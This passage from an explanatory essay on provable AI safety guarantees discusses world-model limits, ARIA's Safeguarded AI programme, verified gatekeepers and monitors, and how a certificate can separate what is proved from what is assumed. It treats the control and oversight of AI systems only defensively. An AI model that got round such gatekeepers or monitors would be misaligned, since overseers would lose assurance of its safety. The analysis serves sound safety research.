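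Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if nobody can build an accurate enough world model, then presumably nobody can ensure that the system meets its specification. That is right for most ambitious specifications, but a crude limit is enough for some simpler ones. If the company keeps so little gas in the vessel that no explosion could reach the nearest house, it doesn't need to list the ways an explosion might start.

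### What a certificate can honestly claim

The British research agency ARIA funds a programme to develop tools for such guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's goal as "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" for code, control systems and models that AI produces. The programme's original plan, from 2024, was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann explains in the programme's May 2026 statement, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

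Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because people design computers and can list their states far more completely than those of a city or a human body. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The programme is intended to extend to energy grids, supply chains and medical devices, where missing variables are a greater danger.

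Ammann expects that as AI does more of the work of finding proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme's goals therefore include tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and monitors that compare observations with the model. Another goal is a mathematical framework that can represent uncertainty with or without definite probabilities. Credal sets would fit such a framework, but people would still have to decide which variables to include.

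Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learned models in their survey of work up to September 2026. A model may keep all the information needed to predict rewards and still lose information that matters for safety. They name two promising methods for keeping such information, but find that neither provides a general certificate that a model has kept enough.

A company could still give a useful certificate for the vessel's controller if it separated what it had proved from what it had assumed. The certificate could read, "If our world model includes everything that affects whether this vessel harms anyone in the next 30 days, the probability of harm is at most one in a million. Judging by how earlier models turned out, there is up to a 1% chance that the model leaves something out, and our proof does not reduce that chance."
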